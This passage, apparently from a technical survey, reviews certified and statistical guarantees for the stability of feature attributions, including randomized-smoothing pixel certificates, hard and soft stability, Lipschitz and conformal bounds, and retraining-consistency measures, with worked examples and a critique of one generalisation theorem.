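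Levine and colleagues extended this to attributions. They score each pixel between 0 and 1 and average the scores over noisy copies of the image, much as SmoothGrad does. If two pixels have averages $\bar h_i$ and $\bar h_j$, pixel $i$ stays ahead for every perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar h_j)\Big].$$

This radius, like Chen and colleagues', is a gap divided by a maximum rate of change, but here the rate is known. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and averages of 0.9 and 0.3, the radius is 0.09.

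They then turn the pairwise result into a guarantee about how many of the top $K$ pixels stay in the top $K$. At least $i$ of them do if each of the top $i$ is certain to stay ahead of every pixel ranked $2K-i$ or lower. If fewer than $i$ stayed, more than $K-i$ newcomers would enter the top $K$, and at least one would come from rank $2K-i$ or lower. That newcomer would have overtaken one of the top $i$, which the condition rules out. For example, to certify that 80 of the top 100 stay, the first 80 pixels must be certain to stay ahead of those ranked 120 or lower, so near-ties around rank 100 don't matter.

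The theorem guaranteed almost nothing for SmoothGrad, even after Levine and colleagues rescaled its scores to fit. With the usual 50 samples and 150,528 scores, each average could be off by up to 0.395 at 95 per cent confidence. Two scores would therefore have to differ by at least 0.79, on a scale with a maximum of 1, for their order to be guaranteed. Taking 8,192 samples reduced the possible error to 0.031, but the guarantees were still too weak to be useful.

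Sparsified SmoothGrad gives a score of 1 to a fixed fraction of the pixels with the largest gradients in each noisy copy and 0 to the rest. A pixel's average score across the copies is the share of copies in which it is in that top group. A version with graded scores worked nearly as well once it capped the top 1 per cent of pixels at 1, which suggests that a few extreme gradients had been compressing all the other scores into a narrow range.

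Sparsifying also gives a rule of thumb when the top group contains $K/2$ pixels. With many samples and a perturbation much smaller than the noise, a pixel that is in the top group in at least half of the copies will stay in the top $K$. This is because the shares of all the pixels add up to $K/2$, so at most $K$ pixels can have a share of one half or more.

The proven guarantees cover only tiny perturbations. On ImageNet, Levine and colleagues certified the overlap of the top 20 per cent of attribution values for perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 0.03, on pixel intensities from 0 to 1. That is enough to change 58 of the 150,528 intensities by one grey level out of 255. The certificate can also understate stability. A variant that averages squared gradients gets no useful guarantee from the same theorem, yet under real attacks on CIFAR-10 images it did about as well as a relaxed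 form of their method.

### A certificate for each pixel

An overlap of 80 per cent doesn't identify which pixels to trust. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify pixels one by one. For each noisy copy of the image, they run an explanation method and mark every pixel as in or out of the top $K$ per cent. A pixel whose mark is the same in more than a share $\tau$ of the copies gets a certificate with radius

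$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

and the procedure abstains on the others. With their default settings of $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is 0.10. They take 100 noisy copies per image, and a pixel needs well over 75 matching marks because the test has to rule out luck at a confidence of 99.9 per cent.

Within the radius, a certified pixel's majority mark cannot change, so the pixel can't switch from important to unimportant. Anani and colleagues make the stronger claim that the procedure's output for the pixel stays the same. But near the edge of the radius, a share of 76 per cent can fall to about 51 per cent, which is below the threshold, so a new run on the perturbed image could abstain and the pixel would lose its certificate.

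Certification works with any explanation method because it only requires running that method. Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images that two of the networks had classified with high confidence. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) stood out when applied at the level of the input pixels. RISE covers random parts of the image and scores pixels by how the output responds. LRP passes the output back through the layers while conserving its total. The plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels.

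The gradient did very well in the final layer, but on a ResNet-18 this was because it produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. Anani and colleagues also arranged images from different classes in two-by-two grids and checked whether the certified top pixels fell in the image of the class being explained. For the final-layer gradient, the pixels fell there about as often as expected by chance.

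The share of certified pixels can also be misleading when $K$ is small. If a method ranked the pixels at random and $K$ were 5, each pixel would be outside the top group in 95 per cent of the noisy copies, so with enough samples the procedure would certify every pixel as unimportant. At $K = 50$, it would certify none of them.

Smoothing the attribution doesn't change the classifier, so the model's ordinary accuracy doesn't fall. However, each vote explains the network's response to a noisy image, so the relevant accuracy is its accuracy on noisy copies, and Anani and colleagues acknowledge that stronger noise degrades the network's performance. Noise with $\sigma = 0.15$ protects against a shift of 0.10, but it typically moves a 224-by-224 colour image by an $\ell_2$ distance of about 58.

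If pixel values run from 0 to 1, rounding them to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file changes the image by about 0.44, over four times the certified radius. Changing every value by 8 levels, as in Ghorbani and colleagues' attack on the truck, can change it by about 12. Raising $\sigma$ or $\tau$ increases the radius, but for most methods fewer pixels then qualify.

### Does the prediction survive when features are added?

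Other certificates bearing the name "stability" concern a different property. Suppose someone keeps only the selected features of an input and blanks out the rest. Xue and colleagues ask whether the prediction from those features stays the same when up to $r$ more are put back. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) calls this **hard stability**. The selection $\alpha$ is a list of ones and zeros, and it is hard-stable with radius $r$ if

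$$f(x \odot \alpha') \cong f(x \odot \alpha) \quad \text{for every } \alpha' \text{ that adds at most } r \text{ features to } \alpha ,$$

where $\odot$ blanks out the features marked 0 and $\cong$ means that the predicted class is the same.

Testing hard stability does not perturb the original input, and the explanation method runs only once, so a hard-stable selection can still change when the input changes slightly. For the loan applicant, savings alone, with income and age set to zero, give a score of 0.075, which means refusal. Adding either income or age still means refusal, so the selection "savings" is hard-stable with radius 1. Yet a change of 0.03 in savings and income is enough to replace savings as the feature with the top gradient score. The selection also fails to reproduce the original prediction, which was to grant the loan. A selection of every feature is hard-stable at any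 radius, because there is nothing left to add. Hard stability therefore means little unless the selection is small and reproduces the original prediction.

Checking every possible addition is impractical, so Xue and colleagues smooth the classifier. Their smoothed model averages the outputs of $f$ over many copies of the input, each of which keeps every feature with probability $\lambda$ and blanks it out otherwise. An added feature can matter only in the copies that keep it, so it changes each class probability by at most $\lambda$. If the leading class is ahead of the next by $g$, the prediction is safe as long as

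$$r < \frac{g}{2\lambda} .$$

Since $g$ can't exceed 1, certifying one added feature requires dropping at least half of the features on average, and certifying five requires dropping at least nine tenths. Masking this heavy badly reduces accuracy. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier.

### From every addition to most additions

**Soft stability** is measured by the stability rate $\tau_r$, the probability that the prediction stays the same when $\alpha'$ is drawn at random from all selections that add at most $r$ features. A rate of 1 is hard stability, because the prediction then stays the same for every such selection.

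Estimating the rate takes only random sampling. Draw $N$ selections, run the original classifier on each and count how often the class stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} .$$

For a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 90 per cent confidence, this is $\ln 20 / 0.02 = 149.8$, so 150 samples. The number doesn't depend on the model, the number of features or $r$, but it rises quickly as the tolerance narrows:

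| Tolerance | 90% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 150 | 265 |
| ±5 points | 600 | 1,060 |
| ±1 point | 14,979 | 26,492 |

For an image of a cardoon, adding up to four patches left the class unchanged in 96.7 per cent of 150 samples. In another example, LIME had selected 44 per cent of a photograph of a penguin. The older certificate covered adding one patch, while the new one covered adding up to five with high probability.

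The penguin figures measure different things, because the older certificate allows no exceptions and applies to a smoothed model. Allowing exceptions can make a serious difference. Suppose 100 patches remain outside the selection and adding one of them always changes the prediction. That patch appears in only about 4 per cent of the random additions of up to four patches, so the stability rate is about 96 per cent even though the hard radius is zero. Someone testing the patches one at a time would find the harmful one in at most 100 tries.

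Most of the selections with up to four extra patches have exactly four, so the rate also depends little on what happens when only one is added. The 2025 paper mentions a more conservative version that measures the rate separately for each number of additions and takes the lowest. This would help when a single addition does more damage than several, but it would still miss a rare bad patch.

Light smoothing can also raise the guaranteed stability rate. If the paper's theory guarantees a rate of at least $1-Q$ for the original model, it guarantees at least $1-\lambda Q$ for the smoothed model. With $Q = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, the guaranteed rate rises from 80 to 84 per cent while the model still receives four fifths of the features. The true rate needn't rise by the same amount, because the theorem compares lower bounds.

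### Bounds for methods that remove features

SHAP and similar methods compare outputs with and without each feature. They don't use the input gradient, so certifying their stability doesn't require a limit on curvature. *On the Robustness of Removal-based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) bounds how much a perturbation can change these attributions.

For Shapley values with a fixed baseline, a bound of this kind takes only a few lines. Suppose the output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance the input moves. A perturbation $\delta$ then changes the output for each subset of features by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. A feature's contribution is the difference between two such outputs, so it changes by at most $2L\|\delta\|_2$, and so does its average over all orders. For $d$ features together,

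$$\|I(x+\delta) - I(x)\|_2 \le 2L\sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

If a method fills in missing features with values that are typical given the remaining features, perturbing the input also changes those values, so the bound needs an extra term.

This argument works for ReLU networks, because a jump in the slope doesn't make the output jump, but the bound is very loose. In the loan model with all features between 0 and 1, $L$ is about 1.55. For the usual attack on savings and income, the bound is 0.23, while the Shapley values change by only 0.003. The bound on single scores also guarantees the order of two features as long as $4L\|\delta\|_2$ is smaller than their gap. This certifies that age stays ahead of savings up to a distance of 0.010, although the order actually flips at about 0.12.

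A small $L$ is also hard to prove for a deep network. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* notes that the exact constant is often intractable to compute and difficult to approximate. As with curvature, searching gives an underestimate, which can't support a guarantee.

### Catching an attack that changes the prediction

All the attacks so far leave the predicted class unchanged. In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) consider an attacker who changes a few words of a text to cause a wrong prediction and wants the explanation not to point to those words. They guarantee that at least a certain number of the changed words appear among the top $e$ features in the explanation of the new prediction.

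It applies to a particular kind of model, which classifies many random groups of $k$ words out of $d$ and takes a majority vote. For the winning class $\hat y$, the score of word $i$ is

$$I_i = \frac{1}{d}\,\Pr\big(\text{a group votes for } \hat y \;\big|\; \text{the group contains word } i\big).$$

The scores add up to the winning class's share of the vote. Wang and Jia also prove that the scores rank the words in the same order as the ensemble's Shapley values, which would take far more computation.

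The guarantee works because an attacker can change only the votes of groups that contain a changed word. Suppose a 50-word text has two possible classes, each group has 10 words, and the original class leads by 60 per cent to 40. Suppose also that, for every word, 40 per cent of the groups containing it initially vote for the rival class. The attacker changes one word, which appears in 20 per cent of all groups. To overturn the result, at least 10 per cent of all groups must switch to the rival. These must all contain the changed word, so at least half of that word's groups switch, and the rival's share among them rises from 40 to at least 90 per cent.

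Any other word appears with the changed word in only about 18 per cent of its groups, so its share can rise to at most 58 per cent, and the changed word must come first in the new explanation. The guarantee weakens when more words change, because more groups can switch and other words' shares can rise from appearing alongside the changed ones.

The full theorem allows for several changed words and for sampling error. Wang and Jia test it with a base model that is given 20 per cent of the words at a time, 10,000 sampled groups and 99 per cent confidence. The guaranteed share of detected words rises with the length of the reported list, the number of groups and the proportion of words left out of each group. However, when 90 per cent are left out, the ensemble becomes insensitive to deleting important words and the explanations do worse on a faithfulness test.

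For an ensemble already in use, the attribution and certificate together add less than half a second because they reuse its votes. In tests where words were inserted to trigger a backdoor in a film-review classifier, the top five words included 89 per cent of the triggers, compared with 49 per cent for Shapley values. Wang and Jia computed those Shapley values on the base model to save time, so the comparison is partly between explanations of two different models. The certificate also assumes that an attack has changed the prediction and can't be used to check whether one has. Some of the top words may not be part of the attack.

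### What each guarantee covers

| Guarantee | Property | Model | Cost or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap divided by curvature (Chen and colleagues) | Order of the chosen pairs of features | Models whose gradient has no jumps | An upper bound on nearby curvature |
| Distance to the nearest crease (Lee and colleagues) | The exact gradient | ReLU networks | Ends at the first crease |
| Overlap under noise (Levine and colleagues) | At least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels survive | Any classifier, but only for the averaged attribution | About 8,000 gradients per image |
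| Pixel certificates (Anani and colleagues) | A pixel's majority mark, in or out of the top $K$ per cent | Any classifier, but only for the averaged attribution | 100 explanations per image for a radius of 0.10 |
| Hard stability (Xue and colleagues) | The class survives every addition of up to $r$ features | The smoothed classifier only | Hides at least half of the features and lowers accuracy |
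| Soft stability (*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*) | The class survives most additions of up to $r$ features | Any classifier, unchanged | 150 predictions for ±10 points; can miss rare failures |
| Bound for removal methods (Lin, Covert and Lee) | Distance between two attributions | Models with a known limit on how fast the output changes | Very loose when that limit is high |
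| Certified detection (Wang and Jia) | Changed features appear in the explanation of the new prediction | Ensembles that vote on random groups of features | 10,000 predictions per input |

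## Does stability carry over to perturbations and inputs not seen in training?

The certificates above apply to one input and one finished model. A lender who has trained a model for stability will also want to know whether an applicant's top features survive other small changes to the same form, whether the next applicant's attribution will be stable, and whether retraining the model next year will change these results. The first question requires a sample of perturbations of one input, the second a sample of inputs, and the third a sample of training sets. The usual theoretical tool is a **generalisation bound**, which uses the error on a sample to put an upper limit on the error over the distribution it came from.

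### Other perturbations of the same input

Chen and colleagues offer a bound of this kind, Theorem 5.2, to justify the wide gaps that R2ET trains for. It concerns pairs made of one top-$k$ feature and one other feature, of which there are $m = k(n-k)$. The true risk is the share of pairs in the wrong order, averaged over random perturbed inputs $x'$ from a distribution $D$ around $x$:

$$R_{\text{true}} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \le k}\sum_{j > k} \mathbf{1}\big[I_i(x') < I_j(x')\big]\right].$$

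The empirical risk uses only the original input. It is the share of pairs whose gap there is smaller than a margin $u$:

$$R_u = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \le k}\sum_{j > k} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x,i,j) < u\big].$$

In the appendix, the theorem reads

$$\Pr\big\{R_{\text{true}} \ge R_u + \varepsilon\big\} \;\le\; 2\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(\mathcal{F}, \frac{\varepsilon u}{8}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{2m\varepsilon^2}{\chi}\right),$$

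where $\varepsilon$ is the excess risk, not the perturbation budget.

The proof replaces the 0-1 count with the ramp loss, which falls from 1 to 0 as a gap grows from 0 to $u$. The ramp loss is at least the count of flipped pairs and at most the count of pairs with gaps smaller than $u$, so bounding it connects the two risks. The ramp loss also changes gradually, so similar attribution functions have similar losses.

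The exponential comes from McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of independent random quantities is likely to be from its average. Feature pairs aren't independent, because their scores come from the same model and input, so Chen and colleagues use a version for dependent variables. It uses a graph in which each point is a feature pair and lines join pairs that depend on each other. The chromatic number $\chi$ is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the points so that no two joined points match. Dividing $m$ by $\chi$ gives an effective sample size.

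The **covering number** $\mathcal{N}$ accounts for the fact that training picks one attribution function from a large family $\mathcal{F}$. It is the number of functions needed for every member of $\mathcal{F}$ to be within a radius of $\varepsilon u/8$ of at least one of them. A larger margin increases this radius, which lowers the covering number, but it also raises the empirical risk because more gaps are smaller than the margin.

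For the loan applicant with $k = 2$, savings leads age by 0.25 and income leads age by 0.20. The empirical risk is 0 with a margin of 0.15, 0.5 with a margin of 0.22, and 1 with a margin of 0.30. If training widened both gaps to at least 0.30, the lender could use that margin with no empirical risk. Doubling the model's output would not help, because it would also double the distances between the functions in the family.

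### Putting numbers into the bound

The Adult dataset has 28 features, so $k = 8$ gives $8 \times 20 = 160$ pairs. The table shows the bound for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, leaving out the covering number.

| Assumption | $\chi$ | Effective sample size | Bound on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 160 pairs are independent | 1 | 160 | 0.08 |
| All 28 scores are independent | 20 | 8 | 1.70 |
| Every pair depends on every other | 160 | 1 | 1.96 |

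A probability can't exceed 1, so only the top row is informative, but its assumption is unrealistic. The pairs "savings and age" and "savings and income" both contain the score for savings, so they depend on each other if that score varies at all. Even if all 28 scores varied independently, the effective sample size would be only 8. Omitting the factor of 2, as the statement in the main paper does, would lower the last two bounds to 0.85 and 0.98, which are still far too high to be useful.

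Chen and colleagues concede that in the worst case the bound approaches $2\exp(-2\varepsilon^2)$ for large $m$. Adding more features then doesn't help.

The covering number loosens the bound further. Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes each attribution function in the family, and the distance between two functions is the difference between their numbers. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $u = 0.1$, the radius is 0.00125 and the covering number is 400, so the best bound in the table rises from 0.08 to about 33. Doubling the margin halves the covering number, but a neural network has thousands of parameters or more, which usually makes its covering number far larger.

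### A sample that isn't random

A more basic problem with the theorem is that McDiarmid's inequality compares a random quantity with its own average, but the empirical risk here comes from the unperturbed input and isn't random. The inequality therefore doesn't connect that risk to the average over perturbed inputs.

A larger version of the ripple model shows that the connection can fail. It sums 100 copies of $x_1 + x_2 + 0.01\sin(100\,x_1)$, each with its own two features. When all the features are zero, the 100 rippled features score 2 and the other 100 score 1. With $k = 100$, all 10,000 pairs of a rippled feature and an unrippled one have a gap of 1, so the empirical risk is zero for any margin up to 1.

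If each rippled feature is shifted independently by a random amount of up to $\pi/100$ in either direction, its score is below 1 half the time, so the true risk is 0.5. The true risk is certain to exceed the empirical risk by 0.4. But with an effective sample size of 100, Chen and colleagues' inequality for a single fixed attribution function puts the probability of this at no more than $2e^{-32}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-14}$.

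The full theorem requires perturbations that preserve the salient features. If this means that the model's own top features stay on top, the condition already guarantees that no pair can flip, so the theorem is trivial. If it means only that the features that *ought* to matter stay the same, the counterexample still applies.

Sampling the perturbations avoids these problems. For a finished model, one can draw independent perturbed inputs, record the share of flipped pairs for each, and average these shares. The pairs can depend on each other in any way, because each draw is a whole perturbed input. By the sampling bound used for soft stability, 150 draws estimate the true risk to within 10 percentage points with 90 per cent confidence, without a covering number.

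This estimate holds only for random perturbations drawn from the chosen distribution. An attacker doesn't draw from that distribution, and stability against one attack may not carry over to another, as R2ET's results on the retinal scans showed.

### What held-out inputs already show

Theorem 5.2 keeps $x$ fixed and uses the feature pairs of $x$ as the sample, so it would not cover a new applicant even if its proof were valid. More training data would not tighten the bound. The best evidence on new inputs comes from ordinary testing.

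For MNIST, Chen and colleagues tested on 600 pairs of images from the test set. If the pairs were independent, each average overlap would be within about 5.5 points of its value for the whole distribution, at 95 per cent confidence. The same image can appear in several pairs, so the margin is probably wider, but R2ET's gain of 27 points over ordinary training is too large to be explained by which test images were chosen.

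The brain-network results are weaker evidence about new inputs because each test input pairs a new network with one from the training set. Chen and colleagues paired them this way to imitate a diagnosis that compares a new patient with a database. R2ET's large gain on ADHD may not hold for pairs in which both networks are new.

A held-out test is enough to estimate a finished model's average stability under a particular attack, but it can't predict how much training data a method needs or explain why stability on the training inputs should carry over to new ones. A generalisation bound could help with both.

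### Explanations that predict nearby outputs

Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, prove generalisation bounds for explanations, but for their fidelity rather than their stability. They study methods that explain a model $f$ near each input $x'$ with a simple function $g_{x'}$, such as a linear one. Their measure, mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, takes a real input $x$ and checks how well explanations made at nearby points $x'$ predict the model's output at $x$:

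$$\mathrm{MNF}(f, g) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\Big[\big(f(x) - g_{x'}(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $N_x$ is a distribution of points around $x$. Despite the name, lower values mean better fidelity. Fidelity is more commonly measured by generating an explanation at a real input and testing it at perturbed points. Li and colleagues instead generate explanations at perturbed points and test them at the real input, because perturbed points may be unlike any real data and a model can behave erratically on them.

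Their Theorem 2 applies when the explanations come from a sample of $M$ real inputs, as in the method MAPLE, which reuses one dataset for every explanation. With high probability,

$$\text{MNF on new inputs} \;\le\; \text{MNF on the sample} + O\big(\rho\,\hat{\mathcal{R}}\,\ln M\big).$$

The Rademacher complexity $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ measures how well the simple functions can fit random labels, and it typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. The disjointedness factor $\rho$ measures how little the neighbourhoods of the sampled inputs overlap, ranging from 1 if they all coincide to $\sqrt{M}$ if none overlap.

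Suppose there are 10,000 inputs. In a simple setting that Li and colleagues analyse, neighbourhoods that each contain 1 per cent of the data give $\rho = 10$, and the extra term in the bound is proportional to $10/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.1$, ignoring constants and the logarithm. If no neighbourhoods overlap, $\rho = 100$ and the same ratio is 1, so more data no longer tightens the bound. Wider neighbourhoods therefore help explanations carry over to new inputs, but a simple function fits worse over a wider area.

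Li and colleagues tested this trade-off on several regression datasets with neural networks and linear explanations. For some neighbourhood widths, $\rho$ grew only as about $M^{0.2}$ without a sharp loss of fidelity. As the neighbourhoods widened, the difference between fidelity on the sample and on new inputs also shrank on most datasets. They warn that neighbourhoods in image data may hardly overlap, which would make the bound trivial. The bound also holds only on average across inputs, and requires the explanations to be fitted on separate data from the model's training data.

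Their Theorem 1 uses the same quantities to bound the model's own prediction error on new data. The guarantee is better for models that simple functions can approximate over wide neighbourhoods. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) gives an earlier bound for the more common fidelity measure, under mild assumptions about the model's local behaviour.

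Good fidelity doesn't imply a stable ranking. The usual attack on the loan application changes the top feature of the gradient. Yet the linear explanation made at the attacked application predicts a score of 0.5159 for the original application, whose actual score is 0.515. Both explanations predict well in the whole neighbourhood, although their top features differ.

### From the model's outputs to its attributions

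*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) does bound stability over a data distribution. It starts from how often the model's output changes slowly. A model is **probabilistically Lipschitz** if, for at least a share $1-\alpha$ of nearby pairs of inputs from the distribution, the output changes by no more than $L$ times the distance between them. The **astuteness** of an explanation method is the matching share for attributions, with a rate $\lambda$ in place of $L$. The main result is that

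$$\text{astuteness} \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for} \quad \lambda = C L \sqrt{d},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is a constant.

The formula resembles the earlier bound for Shapley values, in which $C$ was 2, except that a few pairs may now break the limit. For example, if $L = 1$, $d = 100$ and $C = 2$, and a model meets the limit on 95 per cent of nearby pairs of inputs, then its attributions change by at most 20 times the distance between the inputs for at least 95 per cent of such pairs. This bound is weak, but it applies to new inputs.

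Measured astuteness was above the predicted minimum on average for every reported combination of dataset, classifier and explanation method. This supports the theorem, but averaging over many values of $\lambda$ could hide some values where astuteness fell below the minimum. The prediction also depends on an estimate of how often the model meets the limit, and that estimate has sampling error.

Methods such as SHAP also run the model on inputs with some features missing. These inputs may be unlike anything in the data, so a rate of change measured on real pairs may not hold for them. An attacked input may also be unlike real data, so a pair containing it could fall in the small share that the guarantee leaves out. The result can't extend to plain gradients, because their stability depends on the model's curvature.

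### A conformal bound for the next input

**Conformal prediction** turns measurements on past cases into a limit for the next one, without assumptions about the model. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, an August 2026 preprint by Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, proposes applying it to attributions. The method would sample neighbours of each calibration input and record the upper tail of the ratio used in the local Lipschitz estimate (the change in the attribution divided by the change in the input).

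A standard way to set the limit is to sort the values from $N$ calibration inputs and use the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With 99 inputs and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is the 90th smallest. The guarantee requires **exchangeability**, which means the calibration inputs and the new input are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it exceeds the limit at most 10 per cent of the time.

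The method works for deep networks because it doesn't require a bound on curvature, but the guarantee has limits:

- It is an average over inputs. A lender's attributions could be within the limit for 90 per cent of all applicants but for only half of those who are self-employed.
- It covers the instability that the same sampling procedure would find, not the worst case in the neighbourhood.
- The calibration inputs must not come from the training data, because training may have made those attributions unusually stable.

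The same procedure works with other measures of stability. A lender could run the ranking attack on 99 held-out applications and note the tenth-lowest top-$k$ overlap. The next applicant's overlap under the same attack would be no lower than that value at least 90 per cent of the time.

Exchangeability fails when the population changes. Shakhovska and colleagues show the effect on predictions with a classifier of Telegram messages, whose sets of predicted labels were calibrated to include the correct label 90 per cent of the time. When the model was trained on 2,400 messages from January, its sets included the correct label for 93 per cent of January's messages but only 82 per cent of May's. A limit on attributions could fail in the same way. Shakhovska and colleagues mention a weighted version of the method for bounded changes in the input distribution, but none for unlimited changes.

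They say they tried the method on a deep network, but the figure they cite shows how scarce data and wrong labels combine to increase prediction error. They give no numerical results for the attribution bound, so it isn't clear how tight it would be in practice.

Their other experiments can't settle this because they measure a different kind of stability. They compare one attribution profile for the whole model with a reference profile. The main Telegram classifier is linear, so its profile depends only on the weights and is identical for January and May messages. Their finding that attributions are almost insensitive to changes in the data over time therefore follows from how they measure stability.

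Conformal limits and the astuteness bound both apply to new inputs, but neither is based on stability on the training inputs, so they can't explain why a method such as R2ET should keep its advantage on new data.

### Training again on different data

Retraining a model can change an attribution even if the input stays the same. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) measure this by splitting a dataset into parts and, for each part, training a model on the rest of the data. For every input, they compare the attribution from the model that never saw it with those from the models that did. If an attribution depends on the model having memorised the input, it should change when the input is left out of training.

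They group the resulting distances by whether both models or only one predicted correctly, and ignore cases where both were wrong. Attributions should be similar when both models are right, but they should differ when only one is, because the same evidence shouldn't support two contradictory answers.

Their first measure, **mean generalizability** or MeGe, uses the average distance $\bar\delta$ over the cases in which both models are right:

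$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \bar\delta}.$$

If four such distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, their average is 0.3 and MeGe is 0.77. Identical attributions would give 1.

**Relative consistency** (ReCo) uses a threshold to separate these distances from those for cases in which only one model is right. The separation is measured by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares correctly classified in the two groups. If the distances in the second group are 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, a threshold of 0.4 correctly classifies three of the four distances in the first group and all four in the second, so the balanced accuracy is 87.5 per cent.

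MeGe and ReCo work best together. The lender who prints the same list for every applicant would have a perfect MeGe, because retraining never changes the list. But all the distances would be zero, so no threshold could separate the two groups and ReCo would take its worst value. MeGe also depends on the choice of distance. With straight-line distance, halving every score in the example would raise MeGe from 0.77 to 0.87 without changing any ranking.

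Fel and colleagues tested several network architectures, explanation methods and image datasets, including ImageNet. They conclude that common fidelity measures are not enough to identify trustworthy explanations, since an explanation can be faithful to a model that predicts badly. Networks whose output never changes by more than the distance the input moves scored higher on both MeGe and ReCo than ordinary networks, with similar accuracy. This constraint doesn't limit curvature, though, so some of their advantage may come from its other effects on training.

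The test changes the training data only moderately. With five folds, any two models share three quarters of their training examples. A lender who retrains on next year's applications may replace most of them. A neural network's random starting weights can also change its attributions, even when the data stay the same. Retraining several times on identical data would show how much of the distance comes from this randomness.

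The folds can also help with the question about new inputs. Let $f$ be a model trained on $x$ and $g$ one that never saw it, and let $x'$ be a perturbed copy of $x$. For any distance $\Delta$ that obeys the triangle inequality,

$$\big|\Delta(I_f(x), I_f(x')) - \Delta(I_g(x), I_g(x'))\big| \;\le\; \Delta(I_f(x), I_g(x)) + \Delta(I_f(x'), I_g(x')).$$

The left side is the difference between the attribution's instability when $x$ was in the training data and when it was not. If leaving $x$ out barely changes the attributions for both $x$ and its perturbed copy, stability must carry over to new inputs. MeGe covers only the unperturbed input, but anyone who has trained the folds can attack the attributions of both models directly and compare the results.

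The amount of training data matters too. For the linear Telegram classifier, Shakhovska and colleagues measured the distance between the attribution profile and the reference as one minus cosine similarity. It was 0.13 with 4,000 training messages and 0.33 with 300. The distance was larger with 300 messages for each of the five model types they compared, including a small neural network and boosted trees.

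More training data did not reliably solve the problem for a language model. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was fine-tuned on the same task and explained with integrated gradients, the distance stayed at or above the study's limit of 0.20 for every training-set size and varied widely between runs. The results average only three runs per size, so the experiment is too small to show how much data would be enough.
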